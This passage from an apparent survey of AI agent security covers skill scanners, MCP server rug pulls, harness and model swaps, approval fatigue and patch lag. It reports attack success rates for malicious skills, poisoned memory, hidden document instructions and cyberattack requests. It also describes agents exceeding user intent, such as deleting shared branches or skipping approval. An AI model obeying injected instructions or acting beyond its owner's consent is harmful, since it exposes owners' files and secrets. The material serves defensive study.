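Yang and colleagues tested the three scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They ran SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard with three language models, which is why the results for those two are ranges.

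| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |

ClawHub's rules almost never catch malware, but the skills they flag as malicious probably are. The other two scanners catch far more and produce many false alarms. Most of the test skills came from collections that researchers had written, and scores tended to be lower on skills from real registries. The test also scored each scanner separately, so it does not show how well ClawHub performs when it combines their results.

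On ClawHub, SkillSpector warns against installing 45.8% of skills. If about 1% of skills are malicious, as in April, then only about one in fifty of these warnings is for malware, even if the scanner catches every malicious skill. Some of the other warnings may be for carelessly written skills that deserve some caution. But users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon ignore them.

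Scanners often raise false alarms about normal behaviour. One blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a secret key to an outside server, but that server had issued the key. Misses often occur because a scanner detects malicious behaviour and then dismisses it as harmless or irrelevant, as AI-Infra-Guard did in 324 of its 412 misses.

Skill-vetter, a free skill that guides an owner's own agent through inspecting other skills, had the best overall result. With one of the models, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. Such an inspection is worth doing before installing a skill, especially since two other large registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, had no scanner.

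### MCP servers that change after installation

A scan checks an add-on only as it is that day. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool gains users' trust and its operator then makes it harmful. To study how often MCP servers change, Kraishan collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026 and published the results in September.

The registry lists each server under a lasting name, with a description, the software packages to install and any web addresses at which the server runs. Publishers change these details by adding a new version to the entry. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan took the 8,900 servers with more than one version and compared each version with the next.

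Of these servers, 51.1% had changed what they advertised at least once, and 40.6% had done so silently. Kraishan calls a change silent when a server's description or destination changes but the names that identify the server and its packages stay the same. Most silent changes were probably minor. Rewritten descriptions were the most common kind of change, affecting 36.4% of the servers, and even a spelling correction counts as a rewrite.

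A change of address is more serious. The registry entries of 370 servers, or 4.2%, kept their names but began pointing to a different host, the machine or service that receives the agent's requests. Most were surely ordinary moves between hosting companies, as Kraishan says, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. The protocol has no way to notify users who have already installed the server of the change, so an agent could keep sending company documents to an address its owner never approved.

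The true amount of change is probably higher, because the registry does not record tool definitions. A publisher can change what a tool does, or rewrite the description that the model reads, without the change appearing in the registry. The operator of a remote server can do this at any time without publishing a new version.

Among the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared, and the typical gap between later changes was one day. Many of the early changes were probably publishers correcting a new listing, which would not affect somebody who installed the server a month later. Still, a single check at installation is not enough for a server that changes this often. Pinning a local server to one version prevents unnoticed updates, but the operator of a remote server can still change its code.

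### Whether changing servers are less secure

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for signs of weakness and compared the results with the record of changes for 6,699 servers that had several versions. Those that had changed silently had 2.96 times the odds of at least one high-severity finding, meaning a sign of a weakness that could give an attacker a direct way in.

Odds are the number of cases with a finding divided by the number without one. Suppose 10 out of 100 unchanged servers had a finding. Their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.96 gives odds of 0.33 for servers that had changed silently, which means about 25 in 100 would have a finding. They would be about two and a half times as likely to have a finding as unchanged servers, not three times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so the difference is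 very unlikely to be due to chance.

A finding only means that some code matched a suspicious pattern. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 165 to be real, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision by class ranged from 0.93 for dependencies with no fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, in which an attacker's text ends up in a command that the computer runs.

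Kraishan corrected the results by multiplying the rate for each class by the scanner's precision for that class. For example, the scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network requests without proper authentication. Its precision for this class was 0.71, which reduces the estimate to 6.83%. The estimate for command injection falls proportionally more, from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected rates for the high-severity classes add up to about 7.6% of servers, compared with 11.1% before the correction.

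Multiplying 11.1% by the pooled figure of 0.56, which gives 6.2%, would be wrong. The hand-checked sample had equal numbers from every class, but most high-severity findings in the registry concerned missing authentication, where the scanner was more reliable than average. The correction also removes false alarms without adding the problems that the scanner missed, though these seem to be few, since Kraishan found real problems in only two of 120 files that the scanner had passed.

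The odds ratio of 2.96 was calculated from the uncorrected findings. If the scanner produces more false alarms for servers that change often, part of the association comes from the scanner. This could happen partly because of size, since servers with more code had much higher odds of a finding and may also publish more updates. Kraishan's comparison of changing and unchanging servers did not adjust for size.

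Even a perfectly measured association would not show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that hasty or inexperienced developers tend both to revise their listings often and to forget to require a login. A developer who stopped editing the description would still have an unprotected server. An owner can still treat frequent unexplained changes as a reason to look more closely.

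Popularity is a weak guide to a server's safety. The number of GitHub stars a server had was almost uncorrelated with its number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5%, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%, but the rate did not rise steadily as popularity fell.

### Flaws in MCP servers and how maintainers respond

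Studies of MCP servers report different rates of vulnerability because they examine different things. Kraishan's 7.6% comes from reading source code without contacting a running server. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. The two figures may be close only by chance, because the studies used different detectors and definitions.

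Padilla tested live servers on the internet in July 2026. He ran the full tests on 414 of 640 confirmed servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Some servers may have had more than one, so the share of vulnerable servers may be below 16%. The vulnerabilities included ways to read a database, to reach files outside the permitted folder and to make a server contact its hosting company's internal systems.

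Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the standard way to let a user log in and grant limited access. A server that only looks up public documentation may not need a login, but the confirmed servers also offered 687 tools that could run shell commands with no access control, and few of those can have been safe to leave open. Of the servers found in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so an owner who relies on a remote server may have nobody to report a flaw to.

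Shi and colleagues studied what happens when someone reports a vulnerability in an MCP server, using 53 publicly known vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. In 43 cases, the server passed text from a request into a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Half of all the vulnerabilities were command injections.

Maintainers treated 33 of the reports as a high priority and fixed 8 others more slowly. They replied to 9 reports without fixing the flaw and did not respond to 3. Fixes took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. Attackers can read the reports too, so users were at greater risk during this time than before the flaws became known.

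Four of the 41 fixes left the server open to attack, so maintainers had properly fixed 37 of the 53 vulnerabilities, or 70%. The average fix changed about 204 lines in three or four files. The sample includes only flaws that somebody reported, many of them in popular projects, and maintainers of obscure servers may well respond less often.

Owners who can't wait for a fix may be able to reduce the danger by changing the tool's description. Shi and colleagues added warnings about risky inputs and when the model should refuse, then tried 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 56.6% of attempts with the original descriptions and 6.7% with the new ones. When the model also had to reconsider each call before making it, the success rate fell to 0.04%.

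Much of this improvement came from making the model more careful in general. A warning about the wrong kind of vulnerability reduced the rate to 9.9%, and having the model reconsider each call without any new description reduced it to 2.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers did not report how often the warnings made it refuse legitimate requests. The server's code is also still vulnerable to anyone who can send it requests without going through the model.

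### Scripts and instructions that no longer match

Drift between a skill's instructions and its script can break the skill even without an attacker. If a developer renames an option in the script but forgets to update the instructions, the agent will keep using the old name.

Hereiz and colleagues studied 8,351 Claude Code plugins, using the histories of 1,926 repositories. They found 323 pull requests that modified both a script and a text file in the same skill. They read 64 of these closely, and in 50 of them (78%), the text was changed because the script had changed.

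The 78% applies only to cases in which developers changed both a script and its instructions, so it is not the share of all script changes that require new instructions. In the other 22% (14 cases), the two changes were unrelated, which does not mean that developers forgot to update the instructions. Hereiz and colleagues did not count how often developers changed a script without updating its instructions, which would measure neglect directly.

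In one of their examples, the developer of a skill called alva changed its script to read the secret key from `.env`, which uses a different format, instead of `.alva.json`. The developer also rewrote the examples in SKILL.md to match. If the old examples had stayed, an agent setting up the skill would have saved the key in `.alva.json`, which the new script does not read. The skill would then have been unable to log in, even though its instructions appeared complete.

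In another case, a developer replaced the name of a language model in one script and had to make the same edit in 24 SKILL.md files. Missing one would have left a recommendation for the old model in part of the plugin. Ordinary programming tools can find many mismatches between pieces of code, but they do not check whether English text still describes a script correctly. The language-model audits in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection usually missed this kind of error too.

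Developers spend a good deal of effort on the text. Hereiz and colleagues found that about half of the changes labelled as fixes corrected wrong instructions instead of faulty code. But most of the plugins were new, with a median repository age of only 80 days, so the study provides little evidence about what happens once their developers lose interest. It also covered only repositories with at least ten GitHub stars, which are probably in better condition than most.

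### Fixes that do not reach copied skills

Even a fix released quickly may reach only some of the people who need it, because developers often copy a skill, change a few lines and publish it under another name. Ordinary software packages usually list the other packages they depend on, so tools can identify which packages need an update. Skills rarely have such a list or any record of where they came from.

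Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, measured how many skills belong to at least one clone pair, meaning two skills similar enough that one could be an adapted copy of the other. In the first version of the study, which Hereiz and colleagues cite, the share was 75% of 20,000 skills. In the enlarged version, it was 66.8% of 137,470. The later figure is more representative, because the researchers chose the first sample in the order they had collected the skills, and a few very productive accounts dominated it.

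The result also depends on how similar two skills must be to count as a match, and a looser threshold raises the share from 66.8% to 89.0%. Similarity does not prove copying, since two people who write instructions for the same program may produce much the same text. Exact duplicates, which made up 14.6% of the skills, are firmer evidence. Most of the other pairs had been altered enough that a search for identical files would miss them.

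In 95.3% of the pairs, the two skills had different authors. Suppose one author fixes a script in their skill that deletes the wrong folder. Someone who installed another author's copy will get the fix only if that other author hears about it and makes the same change. The user may not know the original exists, and the first author has no list of copies showing whom to notify.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when somebody reports a problem with a skill, registries could look for similar skills to check. They tried this with 938 skills containing code that can be a security risk, such as passwords written directly into a script. The search found 16,587 links to similar skills, but only 16% of these led to a skill with the same kind of risky code. A similar skill may therefore need the same fix, but somebody has to check its code first.

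The ClawHavoc malware shows why a registry should not automatically delete every skill that closely matches a malicious one. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed Atomic Stealer and searched for similar ones. Many of the closest matches had the same useful instructions without the malware, and only three links led to a skill that also contained it. The attackers had apparently added a harmful command to ordinary skills, so deleting all the matches would have removed the harmless versions too.

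## Changing the control loop or the model

A change to the model or the control loop can alter an agent's behaviour even if its instructions, memory and add-ons stay the same. Owners commonly switch to another model, have the agent split its work among sub-agents, let it do more without a person's approval, or run its tools outside a sandbox. They can make several of these changes in the settings, without programming.

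Safety tests use particular models, control loops and permissions, so an owner who changes one of these needs to know whether the results still apply. If a fork's maintainer removes the safeguards altogether, the original's results offer no assurance. Published tests seem to conflict on how much the harness matters. In some it hardly matters, while in others it makes a model that almost always refuses harmful requests usually comply.

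### Six models in four control loops

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put the same questions to six models through four control loops and scored 60,112 answers. The models were versions available in February 2026, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. The questions came from four benchmarks. Three are multiple choice and test for social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

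The control loops worked as follows:

- Direct: the model received the question and answered it in one call.
- ReAct: the model could reason, use a calculator, a text search or a notepad, and continue for up to five rounds.
- Critic: a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model divided the question into sub-tasks, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results into one answer.

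Averaged over all the questions, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to count a control loop as equivalent to asking directly if their scores were within two points of each other, so ReAct and the critic both counted as equivalent.

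The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows each model's rate of safe answers when asked directly, and how many points that rate rose or fell under each control loop.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
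| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The models differed most on sycophancy. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions, while the average over all models rose by only 0.4. That average alone would suggest that map-reduce had no effect on sycophancy.

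The critic's small average effect also hides a large drop in accuracy on one type of BBQ question. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a passage that leaves it open, so the right answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the open ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The review seems to have made the models less likely to give answers that were plainly in the text. An owner who adds a safety reviewer to an agent could easily cause the same problem and never notice it in an overall score.

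Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points.

### Why splitting the task lowered the scores

Suppose a question describes two people at a meeting and asks which of them forgot the appointment. The options are the first person, the second person and "not enough information". Under map-reduce, one sub-task might be "Who is more likely to have forgotten?", without the options. Nothing in that call indicates that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer, so the model may name one of the two people. The final call includes the original question and its options, but the model works from the earlier replies and may choose the option that matches the name.

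Gringras recorded the input to each call and found markers of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the dividing step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that did the sub-tasks. To find out how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every sub-task and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore reversed 91% of its drop in safe answers, compared with 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

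Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for four models, but probably not all of it. The repaired version also added an instruction to consider the options to each call, which may account for part of the recovery. Longer reasoning was not the main cause. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without dividing the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

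The format of a question affects the score even without map-reduce. Gringras separately gave five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without them. On BBQ, the share of safe answers was 94.3% with options and 99.2% without them. The scoring method also changed, from a program for the multiple-choice answers to another model for the open ones. The experiment therefore shows how much a measurement depends on the whole procedure, but it does not show that removing the options made the models less biased.

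Much of the 7.3-point drop came from asking the model part of a question and then marking the answer as if it had seen all of it, so the drop shouldn't be read as a loss of safety training. The same problem occurs when a real agent splits its work badly. If a user says "tidy the shared folder, but don't delete anything from finance" and the sub-agent receives only "tidy the shared folder", it may delete the finance files however well its model follows instructions. Gringras did not test such actions, so the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that passing the user's limits to every sub-agent word for word would be a simple precaution.

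Owners who run their own tests also need to score them carefully. Gringras found that searching for typical refusal phrases, instead of having a model judge each answer, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An agent's long reply may contain both an apology and the forbidden information, or it may refuse without using any of the expected phrases.

### One model in OpenClaw and KimiClaw

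Wang and colleagues tested complete agents that could act on a computer. They gave OpenClaw and five packaged editions 205 requests for steps in a cyberattack and counted how many each agent carried out. The overall success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw. The products ran on different models, so these rates can't be used to rank the harnesses. For example, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini in the main comparison.

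One pair did have the same model, because Wang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, which KimiClaw runs on. The widest gap between the two was in lateral movement, where an attacker moves from one computer to others on the same network. These attacks succeeded in 8.33% of tests on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw.

The percentages represent 1 and 8 successes out of 12. If both agents were equally likely to comply, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in about 1% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). But this was the widest gap among 13 categories of attack, and the chance that at least one of the 13 would show such a gap could be as high as 12%. In data exfiltration, which means sending data to an outsider, attacks succeeded more often on OpenClaw (3 out of 15) than on KimiClaw (none), but that difference could easily be chance.

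The totals are firmer evidence. OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 requests (24%) and KimiClaw carried out 84 (41%). Many of the requests are similar, so the results are not fully independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The cause is much less clear. Wang and colleagues think KimiClaw's harness is probably responsible, because it coordinates tools more extensively and permits more. However, KimiClaw uses an ordinary OpenClaw Gateway, so the two may share much of their code. KimiClaw also usually runs in the cloud. The two could have had different versions of OpenClaw, permissions, installed programs or neighbouring computers, and restrictions on the cloud network might equally explain why no data left KimiClaw. The comparison is a good reason not to judge a packaged edition by its model alone, but it does not show that any particular change to the harness was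 dangerous. Showing that would require running the same version with the same settings in both places.

### The same harness with another model

Switching models leaves the harness's permissions and automatic checks in place, but everything that depends on the model's judgement may change. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, for example, the older Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an em-dash despite the written ban, while Sonnet 5.5 did not. The automatic check rejected the em-dash, as it would have with any model.

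*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing the model affects security. The researchers ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw, each with five models. NemoClaw keeps the Gateway and the tools in separate processes. SeClaw is a streamlined version of OpenClaw with a sandbox, checks on skills and memory, and other defences. The attacks used malicious skills, poisoned memory, hidden instructions in documents and ordinary requests that could expose passwords. The researchers planted marked fake passwords and searched the agents' output for them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

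| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Replacing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw would have raised the share of attacks that succeeded from about one in five to more than two in three. The same swap in SeClaw would have made almost no difference, but switching SeClaw from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3 Flash would have more than doubled the share. Test results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even in a harness built for security.

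SeClaw helped GPT-5.4 so much partly because it replaced free-text messages with a tool call that has fixed fields. GPT-5.4 often leaked passwords in free text on OpenClaw, but leaked far less on SeClaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro had often blanked out passwords in free text, but it filled SeClaw's required fields with the real ones. Attacks through hidden instructions also succeeded more often against Gemini on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%).

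Malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was used, because their code ran inside the Gateway without going through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load bundled plugins. As a result, SeClaw's users can't install legitimate skills that depend on bundled plugins.

An owner who chooses a replacement model by its score on ordinary tasks learns little about its resistance to attack. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. Both completed 97.2% of the ordinary versions of the tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

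### Science agents and harmful requests

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested four GPT models in five specialised harnesses for chemistry and biology. The researchers gave each pairing of model and harness 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, then compared its answers with those of the same model alone.

A request counted as a success if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the plain requests. The rate was also 2% in the STELLA harness, but it was 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The increase in DrugAgent was smaller for newer models, at 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna and zero for GPT-6 Luna.

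An automated attacker that reworded each request in response to the model's previous answers succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6 Luna alone and on between 8% and 30% in the five harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. But for GPT-5.2, the attacker succeeded on 56% of requests to the model alone, and a harness called CACTUS reduced this by 20 percentage points.

With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, and Lee and colleagues ran the automated attack only once. Differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 2% to 72% is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 judged every answer, so any errors it made in assessing chemistry would affect all the results.

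Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness caused the increases. The system instructions, extra context, repeated calls and tools could each have contributed. One plausible explanation is that instructions to act as a diligent research assistant make a harmful request look like routine laboratory work. Testing this would require removing one part at a time.

### Why estimates of the harness's effect differ

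In the Gringras experiment, the choice of control loop explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure is compatible with a 7.3-point loss from a harmful control loop because most of the variation is between individual answers. Each answer counts as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe, so with about 73.7% of answers safe, the total variance is 0.737 × 0.263, or roughly 0.194. The average squared distance of the four control loops' scores from the overall score is about 0.0009, a little under 0.5% of that total.

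The share also depends on which control loops and benchmarks a researcher includes. Three of the four control loops had nearly equal scores, which kept the loops' share low. Nearly all of the benchmarks' 15.1% comes from the sycophancy test, where only 34.5% of answers were safe. Replacing that test with an easier one would make the benchmark seem much less important, even if the models and harnesses stayed the same.

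Averages over models hide effects that go in opposite directions, as with Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. Lee and colleagues instead reported each pairing of model and harness, which shows the extreme cases. An average helps someone who wants to know whether a type of control loop tends to cause trouble, but the owner of one agent needs the result for that agent's combination of model and harness.

The harnesses also differ more in some studies than in others. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code, each as its developers ship it with the default tools, on 100 everyday tasks with criteria for both correctness and safety. The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, and the study found that the choice of harness had little effect on safety. Several of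 the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first by a hundredth of a point, but their main finding does not favour it. All five are general-purpose harnesses that give a model similar ways to read files and run commands. SeClaw, which removes a whole route of attack, and DrugAgent, which is built for one profession, are much further from the ordinary design.

Finally, the kind of test matters. A multiple-choice question about stereotypes gives a harness few ways to affect the answer, provided that the whole question reaches the model. An attack on a working agent can also exploit its memory, tools and permissions. But even attack tests disagree:

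- *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the harness could alter the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold.
- *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which spreads harmful requests over several turns, found almost no change. GLM 5.1 had rates of 20.6%, 21.8% and 23.4% in three harnesses, and a Gemini model had 92.9%, 91.0% and 91.0%.

If a model already gives in nine times out of ten, a harness can't make it much worse. *V³AST-Bench* similarly found that weaker models caused harm in every harness, while the results for stronger models depended more on the harness. GLM 5.1's steady, low rates do not fit this explanation, so the type of attack probably matters too. An owner can't safely assume that changing the harness will be harmless, or that it will be dangerous.

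### New changes that break earlier behaviour

Owners usually change an agent to solve a current problem, and the change may undo something that already worked. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this harness-level forgetting. The model stays the same, but a new memory changes what the agent retrieves for an old question, or a new rule for choosing tools disrupts a familiar task.

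One system improves its own harness and checks each proposed change before adopting it. It keeps a set of old test cases and counts those that the current version solves but the new one fails. It accepts a change only if this count is no greater than a set limit and the change improves performance on the current task and produces valid output.

Kang and colleagues varied *B* while a DeepSeek model worked through four sets of reasoning questions in sequence. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the model's best score on each earlier task to its final score on that task.

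| Old cases a change may break (*B*) | Final average score | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00% |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45% |

Forgetting grew steadily as the check became looser. Some remained even when the check allowed no broken cases, because the saved cases were only a sample of what the agent could do. Allowing one broken case gave the best final score, since a very strict check also rejects useful changes. The amount of forgetting depends on the task. In a simulated household, the version with no limit on broken cases forgot 10.94% but still scored slightly higher than the strictest version (62.98% against 61.74%).

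In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), a harness acquired a procedure for tasks that require a new test instead of a repair. The agent wrote the test, checked it against a temporary fix and then removed the fix. On an ordinary repair task, removing the fix would discard the work the user wanted. Another change was an instruction to narrow testing after repeated timeouts, which saves time on slow projects but may leave faults undiscovered in others.

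Changing how agents divide the work may be especially risky. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports a maximum loss of earlier ability of 34.7% when the set of agents changed, compared with 5.3% when the tools changed and 4.0% when the skills changed.

Small changes can also interfere with each other. In *HarnessX* (2026), a system kept adding reminders to an agent that handled telecoms customers. The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones, and compliance fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. The automatic check missed the problem because it measured only whether each task passed or failed in two attempts, so a task that had become less reliable could still pass. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the same danger of editing loop limits, output filters and stopping rules together, when edits that work alone fail in combination.

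These experiments measured whether agents could still do their tasks, not whether they remained safe. Agents could plausibly also get worse at following safety rules, and this might be harder to notice. Users soon complain if an agent can no longer book a meeting, but an agent that has stopped asking before it deletes files may seem to work better until it deletes a file the user needed.

### Approval prompts and isolation

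Approval prompts protect only users who read them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. It called the problem approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The paper also describes an experiment that gives better evidence of inattention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less about damage because they weren't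 working on their own projects, but the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

People are more careful when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality, not its safety. Even so, an owner who wants people to consider each approval carefully should require approval only for a few important actions.

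Many users instead turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Such rules often allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

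Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review risky actions. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In the test with 1,053 commands, it blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just under 90%.

Auto mode does less well when a helpful agent goes further than the user intended. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In those misses, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", the agent may delete copies on a shared server when the user meant only those on their own computer. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for critical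 systems.

Splitting work among sub-agents makes approval harder. A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's conversation may wrongly treat everything in the task as the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back. Adding sub-agents to a harness that lacks these checks may weaken its approval system, even if the owner changes no approval settings.

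Isolation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it takes work to maintain. The owner has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer may require an opening in it. Turning the sandbox off is easier, but then an approval prompt may be the only thing protecting the owner's files from a mistaken command. If the owner has turned off prompts too, the files' only protection is the model's judgement.

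A partial barrier may also protect less than its owner expects. NemoClaw's separate processes lowered the average attack success rate by only 1.8 points compared with OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's folder restrictions for agents did not reliably check where a file path really led, so some requests reached files outside the workspace.

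## How forks fall behind on security fixes

When an open-source project publishes a security fix, the fix protects people who install it but makes every copy without it easier to attack. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to find the flaw, then write an attack on copies that still have it.

Developers sometimes withhold details of a security bug to give users time to update. According to Chrome's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, a security notice from July 2025, Google may restrict access to a bug's details until most users have the fix. Google keeps the restriction longer if the bug is in a third-party library that other projects also use and haven't yet fixed. This helps when updates are delayed by days or weeks, but forks can be months late in applying a fix.

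An unfixed flaw in an agent can affect the model as well as the computer. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied 52 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, agent tools and the open-source software they depend on. They wrote an input to trigger each one during an agent's task, and 51 had a harmful effect. In 32 of these, the effect reached the text the model reads next. For example, a flawed file tool could open a private file outside its permitted folder and pass the contents to the model. In nine other cases, the harness removed the sensitive text before it reached the model. The inputs were designed to trigger the flaws, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

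### The two delays in patch lag

Patch lag is the time between a public security fix upstream and its arrival in a fork or an installed copy. For the user of a fork, it is the release delay, which lasts until the fork's maintainer publishes a version with the fix, plus the installation delay, which lasts until the user installs that version.

Windsurf is an AI code editor forked from VS Code. Both editors draw their windows with Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on. They get Chromium through Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. A fix to Chromium therefore usually has to pass through Electron and then VS Code before it reaches Windsurf.

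The flaw in this example is CVE-2025-7656 (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue). OSV's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025) was published on 15 July 2025 and gives Chrome 138.0.7204.157 as the first fixed version. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) dates the next relevant release of VS Code to 11 September. Makarius (2025), in *Isabelle/VSCode*, lists its Chromium version as 138.0.7204.235, which is newer than the fix. Windsurf's release notes, now under the name Devin (2026), record a move to Chromium 138.0.7204.251 on 23 October. The last row of the table shows an invented user who restarts the editor a week later.

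| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the public fix |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Public entry for the flaw, with a fixed version of Chrome | 0 |
| 11 September | VS Code 1.104, with a fixed Chromium | 58 |
| 23 October | Windsurf release with a fixed Chromium | 100 |
| 30 October | A user restarts Windsurf and gets the update | 107 |

The release delay was 100 days and this user's installation delay was 7, for a patch lag of 107 days. At least 42 of the 100 days passed after VS Code had the fix. Windsurf's share of the release delay could be larger, because an earlier version of VS Code may already have included the fix.

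### OX Security's test of Cursor and Windsurf

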